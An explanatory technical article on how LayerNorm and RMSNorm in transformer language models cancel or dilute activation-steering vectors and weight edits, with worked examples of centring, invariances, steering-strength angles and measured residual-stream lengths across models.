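# How LayerNorm and RMSNorm cancel or weaken steering and weight edits in transformers

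## What normalization does to the residual stream

Normalization layers bring a neural network's internal vectors to a standard size. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, contain dozens of them, mainly to keep training stable. They also matter when people alter a trained model's internals, whether to change its behaviour or to find out how it works, because whatever a normalization layer removes from a vector never reaches the computation that follows. A change that looks large can therefore have little or no effect if normalization removes most of it.

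Language models use two main kinds, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and the two do not remove the same things.

### The residual stream and two ways to edit it

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. d is several hundred in small models and several thousand in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of two sublayers: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer computes d new numbers and adds them to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything the earlier sublayers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

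A sublayer "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the output of another matrix. The reading weights are the query, key and value matrices of attention, the input matrix of the MLP, and the unembedding. The writing weights are the embeddings and the output matrices of attention and the MLP. The unembedding, the last step, turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next-token probabilities. Most models normalize the stream one last time just before this step.

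Steering means adding a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the stream over prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. A weight edit changes the trained matrices. It might delete one direction from every matrix that writes to the stream, so that no sublayer can write along that direction, or add a small correction to an MLP's output matrix to change a fact that the model recites. Both kinds of change affect the model's answer only through later weights that read from the stream, and in most models a normalization layer comes before each of those weights.

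Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That was fair for their purpose, but the variable scaling is a large part of the problem for someone planning an edit.

### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm with a focus on recurrent networks, a year before the transformer existed. In the form that PyTorch's *LayerNorm* implements, it reads:

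LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ·1) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the d entries of x, and σ² is their variance (the sum of squared deviations divided by d, not d − 1). The symbol 1 is the all-ones vector, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors with d entries and are the same for every token, whereas the layer computes μ and σ² separately from each token's vector. The constant ε, by default 0.00001 in PyTorch, prevents division by zero.

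Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division did the useful work and that the mean subtraction was dispensable. Their RMSNorm drops the subtraction. PyTorch's *RMSNorm* has no bias either:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

In their experiments, the trained models performed about as well, and running time fell by 7% to 64%. Most developers of open models have since switched to RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use it. GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, older models used in much interpretability research, have LayerNorm.

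Gemma 2 stores the gain γ as its difference from one, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes, so the factor in the formula is 1 plus the number in the model file.

### LayerNorm as projection and rescaling

"Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation" is a correct recipe, but it hides what happens to the vector as a whole. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, gave a short geometric account. After the subtraction, the entries of x − μ·1 sum to zero. A vector whose entries sum to zero is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so subtracting the mean amounts to deleting the part of x that lies along the all-ones direction. As a matrix, the operation is

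P = I − 11ᵀ/d

where I is the identity and 11ᵀ is the d × d matrix with a one in every position. P is the centring matrix, and Px is x with its mean removed. The standard deviation fits the same picture: σ equals the length of Px divided by √d. Dividing by σ therefore gives Px a length of exactly √d, whatever its length was before. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, turn this into a three-step recipe. Remove the component along the all-ones direction, divide what remains by its length, and multiply by √d.

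Brody and colleagues dropped γ, β and ε for simplicity. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, keeps all three:

LayerNorm(x) = √d · γ ⊙ Px / √(|Px|² + dε) + β

This form is the most useful for judging an edit because x appears in it only as Px. An edit that leaves Px unchanged cannot change the output. If an edit changes the length of Px but not its direction, the output changes only because of ε, and usually very little.

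Brody and colleagues also describe how LayerNorm maps many inputs to the same output. For a unit vector w perpendicular to the all-ones vector 1, consider the plane of combinations a·w + b·1. LayerNorm sends every point with positive a to √d·w, every point with negative a to −√d·w, and every point with a = 0 to the zero vector. Gupta and colleagues call the process irreversible, since γ and β are the same for all tokens and so can't restore a mean and length that differ from one token to the next. These are only two numbers out of several thousand, but an edit is a single chosen vector, and much of its size can go into changing them.

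LayerNorm applies the gain γ after the projection, so every LayerNorm in the model deletes the all-ones direction from its input, whatever the value of γ. The gain can change which direction is missing from the output. Riechers shows that, with β subtracted and no gain equal to zero, the outputs are perpendicular to the vector of reciprocals 1/γ, and in general not to the all-ones vector.

With LayerNorm, rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it preserves the model's behaviour only if the rotation leaves the all-ones direction in place, because the projection removes the component along that direction. This qualifies Elhage and colleagues' observation that such rotations don't change the model's behaviour, so no direction in the stream is special.

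### What each layer ignores

Two invariances follow from the formulas. Apart from the effect of ε,

LN(x + c·1) = LN(x) for every number c

Norm(c·x) = Norm(x) for every c above 0

where LN is LayerNorm and Norm is either of the two. RMSNorm has the scale invariance and lacks the shift invariance. A vector of four numbers is enough to show the difference, with γ set to ones, β to zeros and ε left out:

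| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| x = (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| x + 5·1 = (8, 6, 4, 6) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.30, 0.97, 0.65, 0.97) |
| 10·x = (30, 10, −10, 10) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

The mean of x is 1, so Px = (2, 0, −2, 0). The variance is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and dividing by √2 gives the first LayerNorm entry. Adding 5 to every entry raises the mean to 6, and subtracting 6 gives the same Px. For RMSNorm, the mean square of x is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so the divisor is √3, or 1.73. After the addition, the mean square is 38 and the divisor is 6.16. The four outputs are now close together because the added part dominates the vector. Zhang and Sennrich note that the two layers agree exactly when the input's mean is already zero, and Gupta and colleagues found that the residual streams of real models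 have a mean close to zero on average.

ε affects the two invariances differently. The mean subtraction happens before ε enters, so the shift invariance is exact. The scale invariance needs σ² to be much larger than ε. Multiply x by 0.001 and its variance drops to 0.000002, below PyTorch's default ε, and LayerNorm then returns (0.58, 0, −0.58, 0).

Two statements in the literature can mislead here. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) attributes RMSNorm's scale invariance to its omission of mean subtraction, but LayerNorm is scale-invariant too. A table in the original LayerNorm paper lists the method as not invariant to a shift of the whole dataset. Ba and colleagues were normalizing Wx, not x, so a shift of x first passes through W and generally comes out in a direction that mean subtraction doesn't remove. They add that normalizing before a weight matrix gives no invariance to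 changes in that matrix. Today's transformers usually normalize in this order, so doubling a matrix that reads from the residual stream doubles its output.

Shift invariance holds across successive LayerNorms, but scale invariance holds only for a single normalization layer. Suppose a sublayer reads x through a LayerNorm and writes u = (0, 2, 0, −2) to the stream, and the next LayerNorm receives x + u and returns (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding 5 to every entry of x beforehand changes neither u nor the next LayerNorm's output. The added 5 stays in the stream, but every LayerNorm removes it from its output. Multiplying x by 10 instead also leaves u unchanged, but the next LayerNorm then returns (1.41, 0.14, −1.41, −0.14), because u is small relative to the enlarged x. Rescaling the stream partway through a model can therefore change the model's output a great deal.

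### Where the normalization sits

All of this depends on what the layer is normalizing. The original transformer of 2017 placed LayerNorm after each residual addition, and so did BERT, an influential early language model. With F for a sublayer, the update is

x ← Norm(x + F(x))

Most later models normalize a copy of the stream on its way into the sublayer:

x ← x + F(Norm(x))

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes both forms, calling them Post-LN and Pre-LN, and explains why Pre-LN is easier to train. At the start of training, Post-LN produces large gradients near the output, so developers have to start with a very small learning rate and raise it slowly. When Xiong and colleagues skipped this warm-up, a Post-LN translation model scored 8.45 instead of about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. *Small-Scale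 Experiments* (2026) sampled some 1,500 configurations of between 4 and 134 million parameters and also found Post-LN harder to tune throughout.

In a Pre-LN model, only the final normalization acts on the stream itself, so the stream tends to grow as sublayers add to it. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the stream's length rose with depth, most steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In a Post-LN model, each normalization acts on the main path and resets the stream's length. *SiameseNorm* (2026) classifies designs by whether normalization acts on the main path or on a side branch. The effect of an edit therefore also depends on exactly where it is inserted. A vector added to a Post-LN stream just after a normalization reaches the next sublayer with its length and all-ones component unaltered.

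A third position is the sublayer's output, before the addition. Some models normalize there and at the input too:

x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) call this Peri-LN in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*. Other models normalize only the output, x ← x + Norm(F(x)), and their sublayers read the unnormalized stream. In both designs, multiplying a sublayer's entire output by a positive constant changes nothing, because the output normalization divides the constant out.

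Pre-LN remains the most common choice in open models. Of the 16 models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined, twelve are Pre-LN, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B normalize both input and output, and two sizes of OLMo 2 normalize only the output. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) classes the newer Qwen3.5-4B as Pre-LN with RMSNorm and reports that Gemma models have normalized both input and output since Gemma 2. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), OLMo 3 keeps OLMo 2's arrangement and also applies RMSNorm to queries and keys.

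The names for normalization placements are less reliable than the formulas. Kan and colleagues list OLMo 2 under Peri-LN, while *LayerRoPE* calls it Post-Norm, even though OLMo 2 does not normalize after the residual addition as the 2017 transformer did. Reading a model's code is a faster way to find out where it normalizes than relying on its label.

A typical current open model applies RMSNorm before each sublayer, which makes the sublayer's input invariant to the scale of the residual stream. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which has the same invariance and also removes the component along the all-ones direction.

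Some of the newest large models replace the single residual stream vector with several vectors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes a residual stream of several d-dimensional vectors, which are combined using learned weights into one d-dimensional input for each layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how each sublayer in Kimi K3 draws on up to nine stored vectors: the embedding, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the running sum of the current block. A steering vector added to one of these vectors is multiplied by a mixing weight before it reaches any sublayer, so a calculation of its strength has to include that weight.

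## Removing the part of an edit that LayerNorm discards

Adding the same constant to every entry of a LayerNorm's input doesn't change its output. If every sublayer and the unembedding read the residual stream through a LayerNorm, then adding c·1 (the constant c in every entry) to the stream doesn't change the model's logits (the scores it gives to the tokens in its vocabulary), however large c is. Any steering vector whose entries don't sum to zero therefore has a component along 1 that has no effect on the logits.

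### Why the shift changes no logit

In a Pre-LN model with LayerNorm throughout, we can replace one token's residual stream vector x with x + c·1 partway through the model and compare the edited run with the original.

1. The next sublayer receives LN(x + c·1), which equals LN(x). Its input is the same as in the original run, so its output u is the same too. Attention also reads the vectors of other tokens, but it reads each of them through the same LayerNorm, so the shift is gone before attention computes any query, key or value.
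2. The sublayer adds u to the stream. The stream is now (x + u) + c·1, which is the original run's vector plus the same shift as before.
3. This is the starting situation again, one sublayer further on. Repeating the argument up to the last sublayer gives a final stream vector equal to the original one plus c·1.
4. The final LayerNorm removes c·1. The unembedding receives the same vector as in the original run and produces the same logits.

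The argument holds for any gain, bias and ε. c can also differ between tokens and layers, since each step concerns one vector at a time. In practice, rounding error from a huge c can change the last digits.

*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this invariance to convert Pre-LN models from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. The method keeps the stream's mean at zero throughout, which makes the mean subtraction redundant without changing what the model computes. Because the stream's d coordinates then sum to zero, any one of them can be computed from the others, so the method drops one. The *further comments* for TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals, likewise explain that the model never uses the all-ones direction, so the stream effectively has d − 1 dimensions.

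The result also holds in real models. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) centred the weights that write to the residual stream and replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT and Phi. The outputs stayed identical, and the models ran about 2% to 12% faster.

The proof fails if something reads the stream without a LayerNorm in between, as the sublayers of a Post-LN model do. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the stream, often reads the raw vector too, so a shift along 1 can change the probe's output without changing the model's.

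### Centring a steering vector

To find out how much of a steering vector v can act in such a model, compute the mean m of its entries and subtract it from each one. The result is Pv, and v splits into two perpendicular parts:

v = m·1 + Pv

‖v‖² = d·m² + ‖Pv‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The first part is inert, and its share of the squared length is

inert share = d·m² / ‖v‖²

This is also the squared cosine of the angle between v and 1. The strength α multiplies both parts equally, so it doesn't affect the share.

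The vector v = (4, 2, 2, 4) has mean 3, so LayerNorm discards its (3, 3, 3, 3) component. That component has squared length 4 × 9 = 36, which is 90% of v's squared length of 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Only the remainder, (1, −1, −1, 1), affects the logits, so adding it gives the same logits as adding v at the same strength.

The share is measured in squared length, so moderate values overstate how much the vector shrinks. At 90%, the length falls from 6.3 to 2, about a third of the original. At 50%, the vector keeps 71% of its length, and at 4% it keeps 98%.

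A high inert share weakens a vector at a given α, but a larger α can compensate. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows, the logits approach those of the normalized steering vector alone, regardless of the prompt. This requires only that v is nonzero with RMSNorm, or that Pv is nonzero with LayerNorm. Under LayerNorm, a vector that is 99% inert therefore still dominates the logits once α is large enough, but a multiple of 1 has no effect at any α. If raising α turns the output to gibberish without ever producing the intended behaviour, the inert share is not the explanation.

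### Lengths, cosines and control vectors

Researchers often compare steering vectors by length or by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. Both measures include the part that LayerNorm discards, even though it has no effect on the model.

Cosine similarity computed before centring can make opposite edits look similar. The vectors v = (4, 2, 2, 4) and w = (2, 4, 4, 2) have a cosine of 32/40 = 0.8, but after centring they are (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), which are exact opposites. It can also make equivalent edits look opposed. The vector (−2, −4, −4, −2) has a cosine of −0.8 with v, but its centred part is also (1, −1, −1, 1), so the two have exactly the same effect on a LayerNorm model.

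Scaling every vector to length 1 before steering, a common way to make strengths comparable, works only if the vectors are centred first. The unit-length version of v has an active part of length 0.32, while an already centred vector of unit length has an active part of length 1, so at equal α the second steers about three times as strongly.

Centring removes only one source of ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's logits are insensitive to a large set of directions, any of which could be added to a steering vector without visible effect. Two centred vectors with a low cosine similarity may therefore still have much the same effect. The argument is first-order, based on the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' rates of change with respect to the residual stream. The paper supports it with experiments on five traits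 and two model families, in which perturbed vectors behaved like the originals. The all-ones direction is a special case, because adding it has no effect at any strength or on any prompt, and this can be shown without the Jacobian.

To show that a steering vector works because of its content, researchers compare it with a random vector of equal length. If the random entries come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the random vector is almost entirely active. When the steering vector has 90% of its squared length in the inert part, the random vector's active part is about three times as long, which makes the steering vector look weak by comparison. Entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a mean of one half, so about 75% of the squared length is inert and the control is much too weak. Centring both vectors before matching their lengths avoids both errors. Shuffling the entries of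 v also works, because it preserves the mean and the length, and hence the inert share.

### How much of a real vector is inert

Examples with four-number vectors exaggerate how much of an edit LayerNorm discards. For a random vector with no preferred direction, the expected inert share of its squared length is 1/d, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular directions add up to 1 and all have the same expected value. With d = 1,600, that is about 0.06%, which is negligible.

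Most activations resemble random vectors in this respect. Gupta and colleagues measured the stream's length and its angle to the all-ones vector, **1**, in their seven models, over the same million tokens of Wikipedia. An angle of 90° means the stream has no component along **1**. The mean angle could be near 90° even if individual activations had large positive or negative components, so the shares below, calculated from their figures, also account for the spread of the angles.

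| Model | Normalization | d | Angle to 1 (mean ± spread) | Share of squared length along 1 | Random vector (1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.5° ± 3.2° | 4% | 0.06% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.6° ± 1.8° | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.9° ± 1.8° | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.7° ± 1.7° | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.3° ± 1.6° | 0.1% | 0.02% |
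| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.5° ± 0.2° | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.0° ± 0.2° | under 0.001% | 0.02% |

GPT-2 XL is the exception, and even there centring would shorten the average vector by only 2%.

The figures above are for hidden states, and they don't settle how much of a steering vector is inert, because a steering vector is usually a difference between averages of hidden states. No one appears to have published that measurement. Subtraction cancels whatever the two averages share, including any common component along 1. But the difference is also much shorter than the states themselves, so a small mismatch in that component can make up a larger fraction of it. In GPT-2 XL, the average state has a length of about 237 and a component of about −47 along 1. If the averages for two sets of prompts differ by 5 in that component, and the steering vector has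 length 20, its inert share is (5/20)², or 6%. If they don't differ, the share is zero. Both values are plausible, and the actual share can be calculated with one line of code.

Two kinds of steering vector may already lack the component that LayerNorm discards. The first is an average of activations from TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library's standard processing centres the weights that write to the stream, so in a LayerNorm model the activations and any average of them already have mean zero. The same recipe run on the original weights can give a longer vector with an identical effect, so vector lengths may not be comparable across codebases. The second is a vector trained by gradient descent. Moving v along 1 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and a vector that starts at zero never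 gains one under plain gradient descent. Adam, however, rescales each entry's update separately and can introduce a nonzero mean.

LayerNorm probably discards only a small share of a typical steering vector, so this loss is unlikely to explain many failed experiments. The likely exceptions are vectors not obtained by subtraction: a raw average of activations, a hand-built direction, or a control vector with the wrong distribution.

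### Whether mean subtraction is redundant

Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. They argue that the step would be justified if LayerNorm models built up a large component along the all-ones vector **1**, or if models trained without the step had such a component. They found neither, except in GPT-2 XL.

This has some support as advice about which layer to build into a new model. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) finds that the mean across a layer is zero in an untrained network, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm start out equivalent, and RMSNorm models plainly work. But Guo and colleagues report some evidence against it. In their small image classifiers, LayerNorm kept the size of the final layer's input in a narrower range during training. RMSNorm fell behind LayerNorm on a translation task after the first 100 passes through the data, and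 it trained less stably on a news-classification task. On a larger image task the two were practically tied, at 57.1% and 57.3% accuracy. These experiments were all far below the scale of a modern language model, so they justify little more than caution about the word "redundant".

This debate doesn't affect how to plan an edit. Gupta and colleagues found that the mean subtraction removes little from the stream when nobody intervenes, but the proof above applies to any vector, including ones the model would never produce by itself. If a steering vector has a large component along 1, LayerNorm deletes all of that component, however rarely it occurs in ordinary text.

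Jiang and colleagues also use the word "redundant", but they apply it to the information in the mean, because every LayerNorm discards it. This is exactly true in any Pre-LN model that uses LayerNorm throughout, including GPT-2 XL.

### The same edit under RMSNorm

RMSNorm lacks the shift invariance, so a shift along 1 reaches every sublayer. If W is a matrix that reads the normalized stream, adding c·1 to x gives

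W·RMSNorm(x + c·1) = (W(γ ⊙ x) + c·Wγ) / √(mean square of x + c·1, plus ε)

The shift adds a multiple of the fixed vector Wγ to the matrix's output and also changes the divisor. As c grows, the normalized vector approaches γ and loses the information in x. The same edit can therefore erase the prompt's information in Llama while leaving GPT-2 unaffected.

The next table shows the results of adding v = (4, 2, 2, 4) and each of its two parts separately to x = (3, 1, −1, 1), with γ set to ones, β set to zeros and ε omitted.

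| Added to x | LayerNorm output | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| the mean part, (3, 3, 3, 3) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0.94, 0.47, 0.94) |
| the centred part, (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1.34, −0.45, −1.34, 0.45) | (1.63, 0, −0.82, 0.82) |
| all of v | (1.34, −0.45, −1.34, 0.45) | (1.53, 0.65, 0.22, 1.09) |

With LayerNorm, adding the mean part of v doesn't change the output, whether it is added alone or with the rest of v. With RMSNorm, all four outputs differ, so centring a steering vector changes the intervention, and there is no general reason to do it.

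An uncentred steering vector affects a LayerNorm model differently after the model is converted to RMSNorm. The conversion methods of Jiang and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues preserve the model's outputs only while the residual stream has mean zero. Adding an uncentred vector gives the stream a nonzero mean, which LayerNorm subtracts and RMSNorm does not, so the original and converted models respond differently to the same edit. Centring the vector first restores the agreement. TransformerLens avoids the problem because its simplified LayerNorm still subtracts the mean.

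### Subtracting a dataset's mean is a different operation

The steering literature also uses "mean-centring" for something else. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, observe that a model's activations share a large common offset from zero. The average activation over a set of fantasy stories, for example, therefore consists mostly of that offset and contains little related to fantasy. To remove the offset, they also average the activations over a sample of general training text and subtract the result from the fantasy average.

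LayerNorm averages the d coordinates of one token's vector to get a single number, whereas Jorgensen and colleagues average each coordinate across many tokens to get a vector of d numbers. For example, the activations (5, 1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 2, 2) each have a coordinate mean of 2, and their dataset mean is (4, 1, 1, 2). LayerNorm's mean subtraction would remove (2, 2, 2, 2) from that dataset mean and leave (2, −1, −1, 0).

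Subtracting the dataset mean can change results a great deal. In GPT-2 XL, Jorgensen and colleagues listed the vocabulary tokens closest to their vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports. All three lists had the same top five, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous", until they subtracted the mean. The fantasy list then began with "enchanted" and "mystical". In GPT-J, they tried to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, by adding a vector at layer 15. Subtracting the mean raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it didn't help at every layer.

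GPT-J has LayerNorm before every sublayer, so removing a component along 1 could not have changed its accuracy. The whole improvement must have come from removing the rest of the offset, which LayerNorm does not remove. A vector that is uncentred in Jorgensen and colleagues' sense is therefore still a problem in a LayerNorm model, and subtracting the mean of the vector's own entries won't fix it. A steering vector computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts already has most of the common offset removed, since both averages contain it.

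## Calculating how strong a steering vector is after rescaling

Normalization divides the residual stream by its length, so a steering vector's effect depends on its length relative to the stream's. Adding a vector of length 10 changes the next sublayer's input a lot if the stream has length 20, but hardly at all if the stream has length 2,000. We therefore need to know the stream's length to interpret the strength α.

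### Converting a length into an angle

Suppose x is one token's residual stream vector, v is at right angles to x, and the next sublayer reads the stream through RMSNorm. By Pythagoras, x + αv has length √(‖x‖² + α²‖v‖²). RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by √d. Leaving out √d, ε and the gain γ for now, v's share of the normalized vector is

share of v = α‖v‖ / √(‖x‖² + α²‖v‖²)

The share of x is the same fraction with ‖x‖ on top. These are shares of length, not of squared length like the inert share in the previous section, so their squares add up to 1. They are the sine and cosine of the angle θ by which steering turns the stream, which gives a simpler formula:

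tan θ = α‖v‖ / ‖x‖

For a stream of length 100:

| Length of αv | Share of v | Share of x | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 84.3° |

The first tenfold increase in α makes v's share seven times as large. The second raises it by only 41%, but cuts x's share from 0.71 to 0.10. Once αv is longer than x, increasing α further mostly shrinks x's share.

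For LayerNorm, the same formulas hold with Px and Pv in place of x and v. Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm then multiply each coordinate by its entry in the gain γ, which can strengthen or weaken v's contribution to that coordinate.

Real steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to the stream. In general, v has a part along x, of length v∥ (negative if it points against x), and a part at right angles to x, of length v⊥. As long as the bottom of the fraction stays positive, the angle is given by

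tan θ = α·v⊥ / (‖x‖ + α·v∥)

The part of αv along x changes only the length of the stream, and the perpendicular part turns a longer stream less. If x and αv both have length 100, the stream turns by 45° when they are at right angles, by 30° when they are 60° apart, and by 60° when they are 120° apart. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, it turns by only 13°. A raw average of activations is likely to have this problem, because activations share the large common offset that Jorgensen and colleagues described, so the average points partly along the stream of nearly every token.

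The four-number example from the previous section shows the size of the correction. Px = (2, 0, −2, 0) has length 2.83, and Pv = (1, −1, −1, 1) has length 2. Pv has a component of length 1.41 along Px and a perpendicular component of the same length, so tan θ = 1.41/(2.83 + 1.41) and the true angle is 18°. Treating Px and Pv as perpendicular would give 35°.

### How much the stream's length varies

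The same α produces the same angle for every token only if all the tokens' residual streams have the same length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured these lengths three quarters of the way through each of seven models, on ten collections of text. The table gives the coefficients of variation of the lengths (standard deviation divided by mean).

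| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 150% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 221% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 479% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 100% |

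An 8% variation in activation length is harmless. A steering vector that turns a token's activation by 45° when it has average length turns it by 47° when it is 8% shorter and by 43° when it is 8% longer. With Gemma's 52.7% variation, the angles are 65° and 33°, so the same edit is strong on some prompts and moderate on others.

The figures for all prompt tokens are much larger because the first token in Llama and Qwen models can have a much longer residual stream vector than other tokens. A steering vector that turns an ordinary token's stream by 45° turns one ten times as long by only 5.7°. Steering at every position can therefore leave the first token's direction almost unchanged.

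The Gemma result may not apply to the whole family. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, took the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. From the fourth layer onwards, the variation in length in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 5.4% to 12.8% across layers. For Gemma-2-9B on prompts from the same test, Aparin and Gaintseva found 51.5%. They suspect Gemma's placement of normalization is the cause, but the 2B model has the same placement, so this can't be the whole explanation. In the seven other models that Dalili and colleagues measured, the variation in these layers stayed below 9% except in GPT-OSS-20B, where it reached 14.6%. Measuring the lengths in the model and on the prompts in question is safer than relying on a figure for the family.

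One remedy is to make the strength relative to each token's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this because a fixed α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It adds

α·‖x‖·v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and tries values of α from 0 to 1. At right angles to the stream, α = 0.1 turns every token by 5.7° and α = 1 turns every token by 45°, in any layer of any model. This corrects for length but not for tokens that already point partly towards or away from v.

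Aparin and Gaintseva give a formula that corrects for both. If c is the present cosine between x and v̂, and t is the cosine wanted after steering, the length to add along v̂ is

‖x‖ · ( t·√(1 − c²)/√(1 − t²) − c )

For a stream of length 100 and a target cosine of 0.5, the steering vector needs a length of 58 when the starting cosine c is 0, 37 when c = 0.2 and 77 when c = −0.2. A token with c = −0.2 therefore needs a vector about twice as long as a token with c = 0.2. For a LayerNorm model, x and v should be centred before using the formula.

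### Small edits and the direction that has no effect

For a small edit, the Jacobian gives a quick approximation. Here it is the matrix of rates of change of the normalized vector with respect to x. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives it for RMSNorm without a gain:

J = (√d/‖x‖) · (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The matrix in brackets deletes the part of the edit that lies along x. The factor in front shrinks the rest in proportion to the length of the stream.

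*KiteNorm* (2026) derives the LayerNorm version in steps. The derivative of the mean subtraction is the centring matrix P, and the derivative of the standard deviation σ is (Px)ᵀ/(dσ). Applying the quotient rule to Px/σ gives

J = P/σ − Px(Px)ᵀ/(dσ³)

and since σ = ‖Px‖/√d, this simplifies to

J = (√d/‖Px‖) · (P − ûûᵀ)

where û is the unit vector along Px. If the layer has a gain, each row of either matrix is multiplied by the corresponding entry of γ.

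The approximation is accurate only for small angles. In the example with a stream of length 100, the Jacobian predicts that the normalized vector, which has length √d, moves by 0.1√d, √d and 10√d, but it actually moves by 0.0996√d, 0.77√d and 1.34√d. A move of 10√d is impossible because two vectors of length √d can't be more than 2√d apart. For strong steering, the angle formula is exact and easier to use.

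Both Jacobians show that a small push along x has no effect on the next sublayer's input. Large pushes along x have no effect either, unless they reverse the vector. For example, subtracting 2x from x leaves −x, which flips the sign of the sublayer's input, apart from LayerNorm's bias. With LayerNorm, a push along the all-ones direction also has no effect, so two directions are lost at each token instead of one.

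The all-ones direction is the same for every token and layer, so centring v once removes that component everywhere. No single correction to v can remove the component along x, because the direction of x varies across tokens and layers. The loss from this second component at a given token is the squared cosine between v and x (or Pv and Px), which averages only about 1/d for a random direction.

### When ε breaks scale invariance

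The cancellation along x is perfect only if ε is zero. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in the LayerNorm Jacobian:

J = (P − a·ûûᵀ) / √(σ² + ε), with a = σ²/(σ² + ε)

After LayerNorm, a fraction 1 − a = ε/(σ² + ε) of the push along Px remains. If the variance σ² is far larger than ε, a is almost 1 and almost all of the push cancels. The same holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square of the entries in place of σ².

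This can matter early in a model, when few sublayers have written to the stream and its entries may still be small. The next table uses PyTorch's default LayerNorm ε of 0.00001 and vectors with mean zero, so their variance equals their mean square.

| Root mean square of the entries | Part of a small push along x that remains | Change in the output's length when x doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
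| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 3.6% |
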